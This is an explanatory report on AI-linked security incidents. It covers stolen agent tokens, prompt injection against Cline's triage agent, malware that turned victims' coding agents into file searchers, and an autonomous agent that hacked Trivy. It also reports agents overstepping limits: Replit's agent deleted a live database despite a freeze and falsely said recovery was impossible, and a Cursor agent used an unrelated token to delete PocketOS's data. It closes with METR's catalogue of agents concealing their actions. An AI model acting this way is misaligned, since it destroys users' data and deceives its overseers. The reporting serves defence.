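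People outside research laboratories are planting instructions for agents, some for money, and widely used commercial assistants have obeyed such instructions in researchers' tests. None of these cases involves a criminal's text deceiving an assistant in ordinary use and a company losing data as a result. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) worried that the lack of "headline-grabbing examples" of real economic harm might keep people from taking the vulnerability seriously.

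Second-hand reports can make a demonstration look like a real attack. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents whose summaries are partly AI-generated. Its entry on the Slack flaw, *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024), describes a risk of harm. But its *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* classifies Capsule's findings as an incident and states that the flaws "were exploited in practice", which contradicts the exploitation status Microsoft gave the Copilot Studio flaw. Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) covered ReLeak under a headline about a "campaign" to steal victims' data, although the "hackers" were Cato's researchers.

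Product makers' assurances that a flaw was not exploited also have limits. Sasi Levi of Noma told CyberScoop that ordinary monitoring tools do not check whether an assistant's outgoing request came from the user or from planted text. Microsoft and Salesforce run their assistants as online services and can examine records their customers can't, so a statement from either company that it found no exploitation is stronger evidence than a customer's silence. But a status such as "Not Exploited" does not show how thoroughly anyone looked.

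The makers do not claim to have solved the underlying problem either. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on." Companies that use Salesforce had confirmed data thefts in August 2025, but the thieves used access tokens stolen from Salesloft's Drift, a sales chat product, and did not need to deceive an assistant.

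## What happens when an agent's access is stolen?

A thief with an agent's access token does not need to get a model to act on planted text, which was the hardest part of the attacks on Slack AI and Copilot. The token works even when the agent is switched off.

### Why agents' tokens are worth stealing

When a clerk gives an AI agent access to a mailbox to handle one invoice, that access usually stays open after the task ends. Security specialists call this standing access. OAuth services commonly issue a short-lived access token and a refresh token that the software can exchange for new access tokens, so the agent can keep working for months after the clerk signs in once. A thief who obtains the refresh token can often keep using the mailbox until someone revokes the token, without the clerk's password or a code from the clerk's phone, because the clerk already supplied those when approving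 the agent's access.

Companies may not know how much of this access exists. By September 2026, GitHub, which stores source code for many businesses, could give large customers a list of the keys and tokens that open their code. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Gives Enterprises a Full Count of Who Holds the Keys*, writes that credentials tend to outlive the task they were meant for, and that coding agents are adding to their number. Some credentials never expire. The list can help a security team find a forgotten token, but someone still has to revoke it.

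Agents' tokens also give broad access. An assistant that answers questions about a company's customers may need the sales database, the mailbox and the shared files. The assistant's vendor may hold tokens for all of them, and similar tokens for every other company it serves. Someone who breaks into the vendor's systems may therefore get into hundreds of companies, rather than just the accounts of one clerk.

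An agent's stolen access is hard to spot in the logs. An agent may read thousands of records in a night as part of its job, so a large export that would look odd from a clerk can pass for routine work.

### Salesloft Drift

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including the chat product Drift. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Salesloft has confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025, according to the law firm MWE's client alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The intruders stole the tokens that linked Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services.

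The thefts from Salesloft's customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). If the intruders already had the tokens in June, the tokens still worked about two months later.

The thief used the stolen access to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, including records of customers, users, possible sales and support cases. The thief then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Larsen and colleagues think finding these credentials was the campaign's main purpose. Support cases are a plausible source, since a customer asking for help may paste in a password. Google's report gives no count of further break-ins that used these credentials.

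Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, though fewer may have lost data. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* also puts the total in the hundreds.

The thief used Drift's tokens directly and didn't need to deceive its model. In Google's account, the theft did not depend on what the chat product could understand or do. Larsen and colleagues call Drift a "third-party application", while The Hacker News calls it an AI chat agent and CyberScoop's headline links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent". Both descriptions are accurate, but "AI agent" could suggest that an agent had misbehaved. Salesforce's core platform had no flaw either. It received valid tokens and returned the data they allowed.

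Google advised customers to look for the thief's activity by checking the Drift connection's logs for unusual behaviour and for requests from certain network addresses. Many of those addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The thief had deleted the jobs that ran the searches, but the logs remained.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Salesloft indicated at first that customers who had never connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Google's investigators then found that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August Google told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google revoked the email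 tokens only after discovering their theft, so the thief may have had access to some mailboxes for a week longer than to the sales records.

This was a confirmed theft of access. It was also a supply-chain compromise because the break-in happened at a supplier, although no account suggests that the thief altered Drift's software.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's *Security Incident Update* suggests that an attacker used one engineer's laptop to submit unauthorised withdrawals, and it doesn't mention AI.

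Binance published a longer account on 3 November. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026), the company calls it an initial report and is withholding some technical details so that nobody can use them to plan new attacks. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) carries Reuters' summary of the report, with the headline figure in Singapore dollars.

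The attack began in June with an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, the systems that store and transfer its cryptocurrency. The engineer was looking for an AI coding product, clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who else worked on the wallets.

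Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, goes too far in blaming "vibe coding" (programming by asking an AI for code). The engineer was still trying to install the coding product, and a malicious advertisement can deceive anyone who searches for software.

In September someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a legitimate recruitment site. The attackers held interviews for a fictitious company, including one with its supposed chief executive. They then had the engineer download a coding assignment to a work computer. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance as saying that malicious code in the assignment ran during setup. The computer's security software did not detect it.

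On 20 October the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to get into the computers of two wallet engineers. One was the engineer they had first reached in June, and on that engineer's machine they found a token that let its holder deploy software on Binance's systems.

Nine days later the attackers logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the credentials they had stolen from the first and ran a malicious script. From 20:05 UTC, five wallets sent 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. Other transfers followed, including about 18,270 bitcoin. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the transfers bypassed the usual withdrawal process.

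Suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers. Salesloft could revoke a known set of tokens, but Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations. This slowed its response, and the last transfer went through at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first.

Binance estimates that about $2.85 billion of the assets had been frozen or blocked by 3 November. The $6.34 billion total is also preliminary and may change with market prices. Binance says it will bear the loss itself. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies the accusation.

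### What Binance's AI tool did

In press accounts of Binance's report, the attacker used the AI tool in one step, to get from the second engineer's computer to the wallet engineers' computers. Muncaster writes that the attacker "accessed an internal AI tool" through the second engineer's computer to compromise the other two. Reuters reports that the attacker used the computer "plus an internal AI tool" to gain control of them. Binance's own list of attack techniques includes "compromised internal AI tooling". None of these accounts describes the tool moving any money.

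Constantin (2026) opens *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by saying that the hackers used the AI tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets", which merges two events. The article later gives the correct order, with the incident involving the AI tool on 20 October and the theft using stolen credentials on 29 October.

The accounts leave out the tool's name, whether it was an agent, how the attackers used it and why it gave them a way into the wallet engineers' computers. The attackers may have typed requests into it, as the second engineer might have done, and the tool may have carried them out with more authority than the engineer had. That would make it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. They might instead have taken credentials that the tool held, as the Drift thief did, or altered the tool so that it infected its users' computers. Binance has since rebuilt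 the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the controls allowed too much, although it may have rebuilt both as a precaution.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, considers the victim's own AI tool the only new element of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other elements as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal says. Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but Segal's list matches the steps Binance described.

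Segal also calls this the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The Drift thefts came more than a year earlier, but that thief used the product's tokens, not the product itself. Segal is right that this was new if the attackers made Binance's tool act for them, but the published details are too sparse to establish whether they did.

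The theft is a confirmed incident, and "stolen access" best describes its cause because the transfers began with stolen credentials. But the credentials belonged to an engineer, and there is no report that an agent had ever used them. Binance is the only source for the AI tool's role. EconoTimes reports that the company plans to invite independent experts to review its findings but has set no timetable.

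### McKinsey's Lilli

On 28 February 2026, the security company CodeWall used an AI agent to target Lilli, an AI platform that tens of thousands of consultants at McKinsey use for research, strategy and client work. The agent got in without a stolen token, login details or a person directing it. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes what CodeWall says it found.

The agent found 22 entry points that did not require a login, then exploited a SQL injection flaw. CodeWall says the agent could read and change the database behind Lilli in under two hours. The database contained 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, some of them about clients and mergers, 728,000 confidential files and 57,000 user accounts.

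These figures measure what the agent could reach, which may be more than it copied. CodeWall built the agent, so it benefits from a striking result. According to Wharton's paraphrase, McKinsey replied that it had no evidence of access to client data beyond the researchers' test. The paraphrased reply does not dispute that the test took place, but leaves unclear whether McKinsey accepts CodeWall's counts.

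The database also held 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how Lilli answers, and CodeWall's agent could have rewritten them. An intruder could have changed the advice consultants received across the firm by editing these prompts, without touching the program's code. A consultant would have little reason to suspect that a slightly worse answer came from an altered prompt, so the tampering could be harder to detect than the theft of files, which can turn up elsewhere. Wharton does not report that anyone changed the prompts.

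CodeWall demonstrated this on a live system, and no malicious intruder is known to have been involved. Stolen access is the closest of the four causes because CodeWall reached Lilli's data without deceiving Lilli's model, but the entry points required no login, so there were no credentials to steal. CodeWall used an agent, but this doesn't change the cause because McKinsey had not given that agent any access.

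Wharton also describes a simpler failure at Sears Home Services, an American repair company. In March 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases there with no password. They held 3.7 million transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's AI chatbots and voice agents, along with customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Some recordings continued after the call ended and picked up noise in the customer's home.

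### Would the loss have happened anyway?

Whether a loss would have happened without the AI can depend on whether "the AI" means the whole product or only the model inside it.

These thefts would not have happened if Salesloft's customers had not used Drift, but the stolen tokens would have given access to the same records if Drift had been an ordinary chat program that followed a fixed script. The AI mattered only if it was the reason a company bought Drift or gave it wider access. Tokens that expired sooner or gave access to fewer records might have protected customers, but a model resistant to hidden instructions would not have.

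It is unclear whether the Binance theft depended on the company's AI tool. The attackers had reached a wallet engineer's computer in June without using any of Binance's AI tools, and by October they controlled another computer inside the company. A group that had already spent months on the attack might well have found another way to the wallet team. But in every detailed account, the attackers used the AI tool to reach the wallet engineers in October. If the tool had privileged access to the engineers' computers, removing it could have stopped the theft, or delayed it long enough for Binance to notice the intruders. Binance has not published the details that would settle this.

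CodeWall's test of Lilli caused no known loss, so the question there is whether the same data would have been exposed without AI. An ordinary document library with the same web flaws would have exposed the 728,000 files. But the system prompts and chat messages existed only because McKinsey had built an AI platform. In the chats, consultants had typed questions they might otherwise have asked a colleague in person. The Sears case is less clear, because a repair company with human operators might also have recorded its calls.

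## How do agents figure in software supply-chain attacks?

Developers build most programs partly from packages, which are pieces of software that other people publish in a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package usually depends on others, so one installation can bring in code from dozens of strangers. The Binance engineer who installed a tampered copy of Homebrew had clicked on a malicious advertisement, but a package can also turn malicious at its usual address, where people install it as they normally would.

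Criminals attacked software packages long before AI agents existed, but agents now figure in these attacks in three ways. An agent may use a malicious package as one of its tools. An attacker may trick an agent that helps run a software project, and so gain the ability to publish a malicious version of the software. Malware already on a developer's machine may use the coding agents there to look for things to steal.

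### An email tool that copied the mail

Postmark delivers email for other businesses' software. In 2025 someone with no connection to the company published an npm package called postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send mail through Postmark. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the impostor "built trust over 15 versions" and then, in version 1.0.16, added a hidden function that sent copies of users' emails to an outside server.

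The security company Koi discovered the change after its software flagged a difference in behaviour between versions. Koi points out that an agent using the package could not have noticed the copying, because it happened inside the tool and the model received only confirmation that the email had been sent.

The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed could still forward mail. Postmark, which had never published an MCP server on npm, told users to remove the package, check their mail logs and consider changing any passwords they had sent by email.

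Koi argues that MCP servers are worse than ordinary packages because an assistant calls them hundreds of times a day with nobody checking. This is only partly convincing, since a malicious mail package in an ordinary program would also run unchecked. Koi's stronger argument is that developers install MCP servers on their own initiative, so the servers skip the reviews a company gives its other suppliers and are missing from its software inventory. Koi sells a product that does such reviews, so it has an interest in making this argument.

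### LiteLLM and the compromised scanner

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use models from many different companies. The cloud security company Wiz sees LiteLLM in more than a third of the cloud environments it monitors (*Cloud Threat Highlights*, 2026). On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions containing code that stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them.

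FutureSearch was the first company to report the attack to PyPI. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malicious version of LiteLLM came in as a dependency of an MCP plugin running inside Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. An engineer noticed only because a bug in the malware crashed the machine, and then used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help find the cause. FutureSearch reports minimal damage and no leak of user data.

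*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the attack on LiteLLM to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically when it built new versions. The build process installed Trivy without specifying a version, and it kept the keys for publishing LiteLLM where the scanner could read them. When attackers compromised Trivy, they could take those keys.

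SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the compromise of Trivy to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw, which exploited a mistake in Trivy's automated workflows in late February and took a powerful access token. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials but left some access open, and a criminal group known as TeamPCP used that access about three weeks later. Nobody at Trivy had given hackerbot-claw any access, so the attack used an outside agent rather than one the victim had deployed.

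LiteLLM's maintainers worked with PyPI to delete the two versions the same day. They replaced their keys, brought in Google's Mandiant investigators and stopped publishing until 30 March, when they released a clean version through a rebuilt release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that customers running the official packaged copy of its gateway were not affected, because that copy specifies an exact version of each component. It also lists agent frameworks and MCP servers among the products that could have installed the bad versions without the user requesting them.

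### The agent that sorted Cline's mail

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its maintainers began using a second agent, running Claude, to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent that read it could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to letting every GitHub user run commands.

The agent had few permissions and could not change Cline's code. But it shared temporary storage with an automated process that published nightly versions and had the publishing keys. A stranger who deceived the agent could therefore tamper with the storage and reach the keys. A reviewer looking only at the agent's permissions would have judged the agent fairly safe.

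The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes more than five weeks of unanswered emails and messages. Khan published the finding on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working.

The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to have valid Cline credentials, and passed the warning on to Cline. Cline replied that it had replaced all the credentials. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent, on users' machines.

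OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no other change to the program and no theft of user data. But the intruder could have used the same token to publish something much worse. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the token. It has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and it says any future automation of this kind will have read access but will not be able to run commands.

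The unauthorised release is confirmed, and a deceived agent is its probable cause, though this is less certain than most retellings suggest. Cline says that an attacker "could" have deceived the agent, but doesn't say that this one did. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with the nightly process between 31 January and 3 February, and considers the agent the most obvious way in, but calls the route unclear.

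### Malware that used the victims' own agents

Six months earlier, attackers had broken into a similar project, Nx, without deceiving an agent. Nx is a tool for building large software projects. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's account of the attack, describes an automated check on the titles of code changes that outsiders proposed. A flaw in the check meant that a title containing commands could make the system run them. The attackers used this flaw to steal Nx's npm token and published malicious versions of several packages on 26 August 2025.

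Nx and Cline both let text from strangers into an automated process that could give access to the keys used to publish their software. Programmers can prevent the Nx mistake by making sure the system never treats a title as a command. Models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data, as David C argued about prompt injection in general, so Cline could only remove the agent.

In the Nx attack, agents were used later, on the machines of people who had installed the packages. The malware collected access tokens without using agents, but it also checked for command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and used any it found to search for sensitive files. It then used the victims' own GitHub accounts to make what it had gathered public.

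Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* uses the leaked data to measure how much the agents contributed. About half of the victims had at least one of the three tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default limits on which folders Gemini could open blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files. The agents took data in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files they helped steal contained fewer than 100 different working secrets.

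The whole attack exposed more than 2,000 such secrets, so the malware's ordinary code must have taken most of them, and the theft would have been nearly as bad without the agents. According to Wiz, an agent's flexibility and unfamiliarity may help malware avoid detection, but the attack can fail if the agent is missing, is badly configured or refuses to comply.

npm removed the packages after four hours and revoked Nx's tokens, and GitHub took down the published data. Nx stopped using npm tokens and now requires a person to approve every release. The harm went on all the same, because more than a day after GitHub removed the data, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. With stolen tokens, attackers made more than 6,700 private code repositories public, in at least 480 accounts.

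### Downloads and victims

The scale of these attacks depends heavily on what one counts.

| Case | Time exposed | Downloads of bad versions | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 hours | No count from Nx | More than 1,700 users with leaked secrets |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | About 9 days before a public listing as malicious | About 1,600 | None named |
| Cline, February 2026 | About 8 hours | About 4,000 | None; Cline found no data theft |
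| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes or 2 hours 32 minutes | About 47,000 or over 119,000 | Mercor; minimal damage at FutureSearch |

A registry records a download whenever a computer fetches a package. Companies test and build their software on temporary machines that often install every package afresh, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads in a day. Some of those machines hold no secrets, and others block the connection that the malware needs to send secrets out. Security researchers also download packages, including malicious ones.

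Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through postmark-mcp. It assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and acknowledges that it was guessing. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September and gives 1,643 downloads before the package left npm, only slightly more than Koi's figure for a single week. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the package as malicious from 26 September. The malicious release is well established, but nobody has publicly identified an organisation whose mail it copied.

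The two LiteLLM download counts differ mainly because they use different end times for the exposure. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites FutureSearch's figure of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, which comes from PyPI's public records. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes. The rates are similar, at roughly 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute. LiteLLM's maintainers say PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes. PyPI is better placed to know because it runs the registry, but no published account reconciles the times.

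SOCRadar writes that 40 minutes meant "hundreds of thousands" of automated installs, given LiteLLM's 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce about 94,000 downloads, including those by users whose settings specified an older, clean version. PyPI estimates that only 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were set to fetch the newest version.

On the Cline attack, Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) repeats the security company StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. It also reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts the downloads as compromised machines in its headline, and treats it as settled that the agent was deceived.

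The evidence from Nx is better because Wiz examined leaked data. Nx has about 6 million installs in a normal week, or about 143,000 in an average four hours. Wiz found just over 1,700 users whose secrets the malware had published. That number is a minimum, since the malware may have collected secrets on other machines but failed to publish them. Wiz also contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most had not known the attack affected them, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence that there were few victims.

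### The 2,500 organisations

In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK published a searchable list based on about 434,000 files that TeamPCP had captured, and linked the files to more than 2,500 organisations. Captured files are stronger evidence than downloads because they show that data left a machine, but they do not show that anyone used the data. The Hacker News (2026) cautions that the totals "are not a victim count", and CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* gives a similar warning about its counts of exposed secrets.

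Other accounts left out the warning. StepSecurity (2026) calls the organisations on the list victims. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes an attack "impacting over 2,500 organizations and 434,000 software pipelines". A pipeline is a company's automated process for building software, and one pipeline can produce many files.

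Most of the affected organisations first lost data through Trivy, a conventional security scanner, rather than through LiteLLM, so they were exposed whether or not they used AI. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the records and found that in 95% of them the attackers had begun collecting data before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The collection started on 19 March, minutes after TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. SOCRadar also reports that the EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, traced the theft of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the European Commission's cloud account to the Trivy stage.

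One company, Mercor, has publicly tied its breach to LiteLLM. Mercor supplies training data to AI developers and confirmed that the breach may have exposed company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to The Record, Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected firms, though it has no way to count the others. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to acknowledge being a victim of the campaign. The figure of about 4 terabytes of stolen data comes from Lapsus$, an extortion group that has reason to exaggerate.

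### What agents add to an old problem

Agents make it easier to install software that no one has reviewed. Programs were already installing packages automatically, as PyPI's estimate for LiteLLM shows. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted the malicious versions. With an MCP plugin, the developer approves a connection to a service, and the plugin then fetches a chain of packages the developer may never have heard of. In FutureSearch's case, ordinary installation software selected the packages without a model being involved in the choice.

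An agent that can run commands may go further and install software because of text it has just read. In the first half of 2026, Wiz found coding agents that processed code changes proposed by outsiders and had permission to alter their companies' live code. Those agents had more direct power than Cline's agent, which could not change the project's code and exposed the publishing keys only through shared storage.

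Attackers can also write part of an attack in plain language. Many security scanners look for known malicious code or suspicious operations, but an instruction to list certain files contains neither and may look like something the machine's owner would ask an agent to do. Attackers can reword instructions easily, and those behind the Nx malware used three versions within hours. Skills carry the same risk because they consist largely of written instructions, so a reviewer who checks only a skill's scripts could miss a harmful paragraph.

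The cases so far do not show that plain-language instructions can defeat a scanner. The Nx packages also contained conventional malicious code, and the maintainers recognised them as fakes because they lacked the signature of Nx's usual release process. Plain-language instructions are also less reliable than code, because a model can refuse them. One of the attackers' rewordings made the models refuse more often.

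Most supply-chain attacks still do not use agents. Supply-chain attacks made up about 10% of the significant incidents Wiz reported to customers in the second half of 2025 and 25% in the first half of 2026, while compromises of AI tools remained relatively rare. The attack that reached the most Wiz customers in those six months was North Korea's tampering with axios, a widely used JavaScript package. It was more than twice the size of any single TeamPCP attack, including the one on LiteLLM.

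## When do agents cause damage without an attacker?

The LiteLLM, Cline and Nx incidents involved attackers, but an agent can also destroy or expose data while working on a legitimate request from its user. This overreach often starts when the agent runs into an obstacle.

Suppose the clerk asks an agent to make a supplier's account balance by the end of the day, and two of the records conflict. A person might ask a colleague, but the agent may look for another way to finish the task, such as deleting one of the records so that the account balances. If the agent can only read the database, the attempt fails. If it also has permission to delete records, and the database doesn't require confirmation, the record is deleted before the clerk sees what happened.

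An agent can cause damage without having a plan of its own. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents in recent tests needed only a broad goal and real-world access to do so. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the hosting company Railway, explains that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which "can drift". An agent also tends to keep going after a mistake, where a person would stop and ask for help. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-aid company Starkey, warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it.

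### Replit and the code freeze

Replit sells a service that builds software from requests in plain language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

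The agent could reach those records because Replit used a single database for previews, tests and the live app, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains. The freeze was only text in the conversation, and Lemkin had no switch to remove the agent's write access to the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his later conclusion that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such services. He wrote that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

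Lemkin is often quoted as saying he told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, "not to do this". The Register reports the remark alongside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so he may not have been talking about the deletion.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that restoring one was impossible. He tried a restore anyway, and it worked. According to heise online, the lasting loss was about 100 hours of his time. It also describes the app as a demonstration, although the deleted data was real.

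Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it "unacceptable". He promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began separating the development database from the live one and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database. When the user publishes the app, any changes the agent made to that database's structure, including deleted tables, carry over to the live database. The user can now stop a mistake by checking the pending changes before publishing.

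### PocketOS and the borrowed token

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, the company's founder, Crane, wrote that the agent was the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it had been assigned a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system used for testing.

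The agent ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It lacked a token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domain names, but the token could also be used to delete live data. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation.

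The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway later recovered the data, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. PocketOS still had a weekend of disruption, because for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether a recovery was possible.

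Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane says that every Railway token has full power over an account and that customers have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single workspace or project already existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both can be partly right. A token confined to staging would have protected the live database, but the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit only where a token works, not which operations it can perform, and Crane wanted one that could only manage domain names.

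The agent also worked under written safety rules from Cursor and PocketOS. It later quoted an order never to guess, which it said it had broken, and a ban on destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the ban did not literally cover it. Most people would still have understood the ban to apply to such a far more destructive action, and the agent's own explanation treated it that way. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

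Railway has since changed its interface to delay every deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it. Its website for human users already worked that way.

### The reply nobody approved at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The technology news site The Information, which saw Meta's incident report, was the first to publish the story.

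The colleague followed the advice, and some engineers then gained unauthorised access to systems that held sensitive company and user data. The exposure lasted about two hours, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. A source told The Information that there was no evidence that anyone used the access. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled."

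The agent did much less here than at Replit or PocketOS. The only access it is known to have used was permission to post on a forum, and a person made the change that exposed the data. The same bad advice from a human colleague could have had the same result. According to Meta's report, other issues also contributed, but the published accounts do not describe them. The incident counts as overreach because the agent posted without approval. The engineer might have caught the error by reading the answer first, but the public evidence does not show that the missing approval caused the exposure.

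### METR's catalogue

Individual stories cannot show whether agents knowingly ignore their users or make mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has collected cases of agents knowingly ignoring their users. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25, the agent went beyond its task and tried to avoid detection or conceal its actions. In five, the concealment could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

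The collection began with METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models, according to The Decoder. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests of those models. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of these 24 happened in real use. Companies taking part in the assessment shared the last two cases anonymously.

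METR grades each case separately for overreach and deception, using four tiers based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. An agent in the lowest tier stays within its task. In higher tiers, agents subvert routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier they resist people who are actively investigating them or trying to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each tier, scoring overreach by how hard the same act would have been for a person and deception by how hard it would have been to discover.

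Opus 4.7 helped grade these cases, and seven of them come from its own system card. A model may rate its own conduct too favourably or explain it too readily, but here it only orders cases within a tier.

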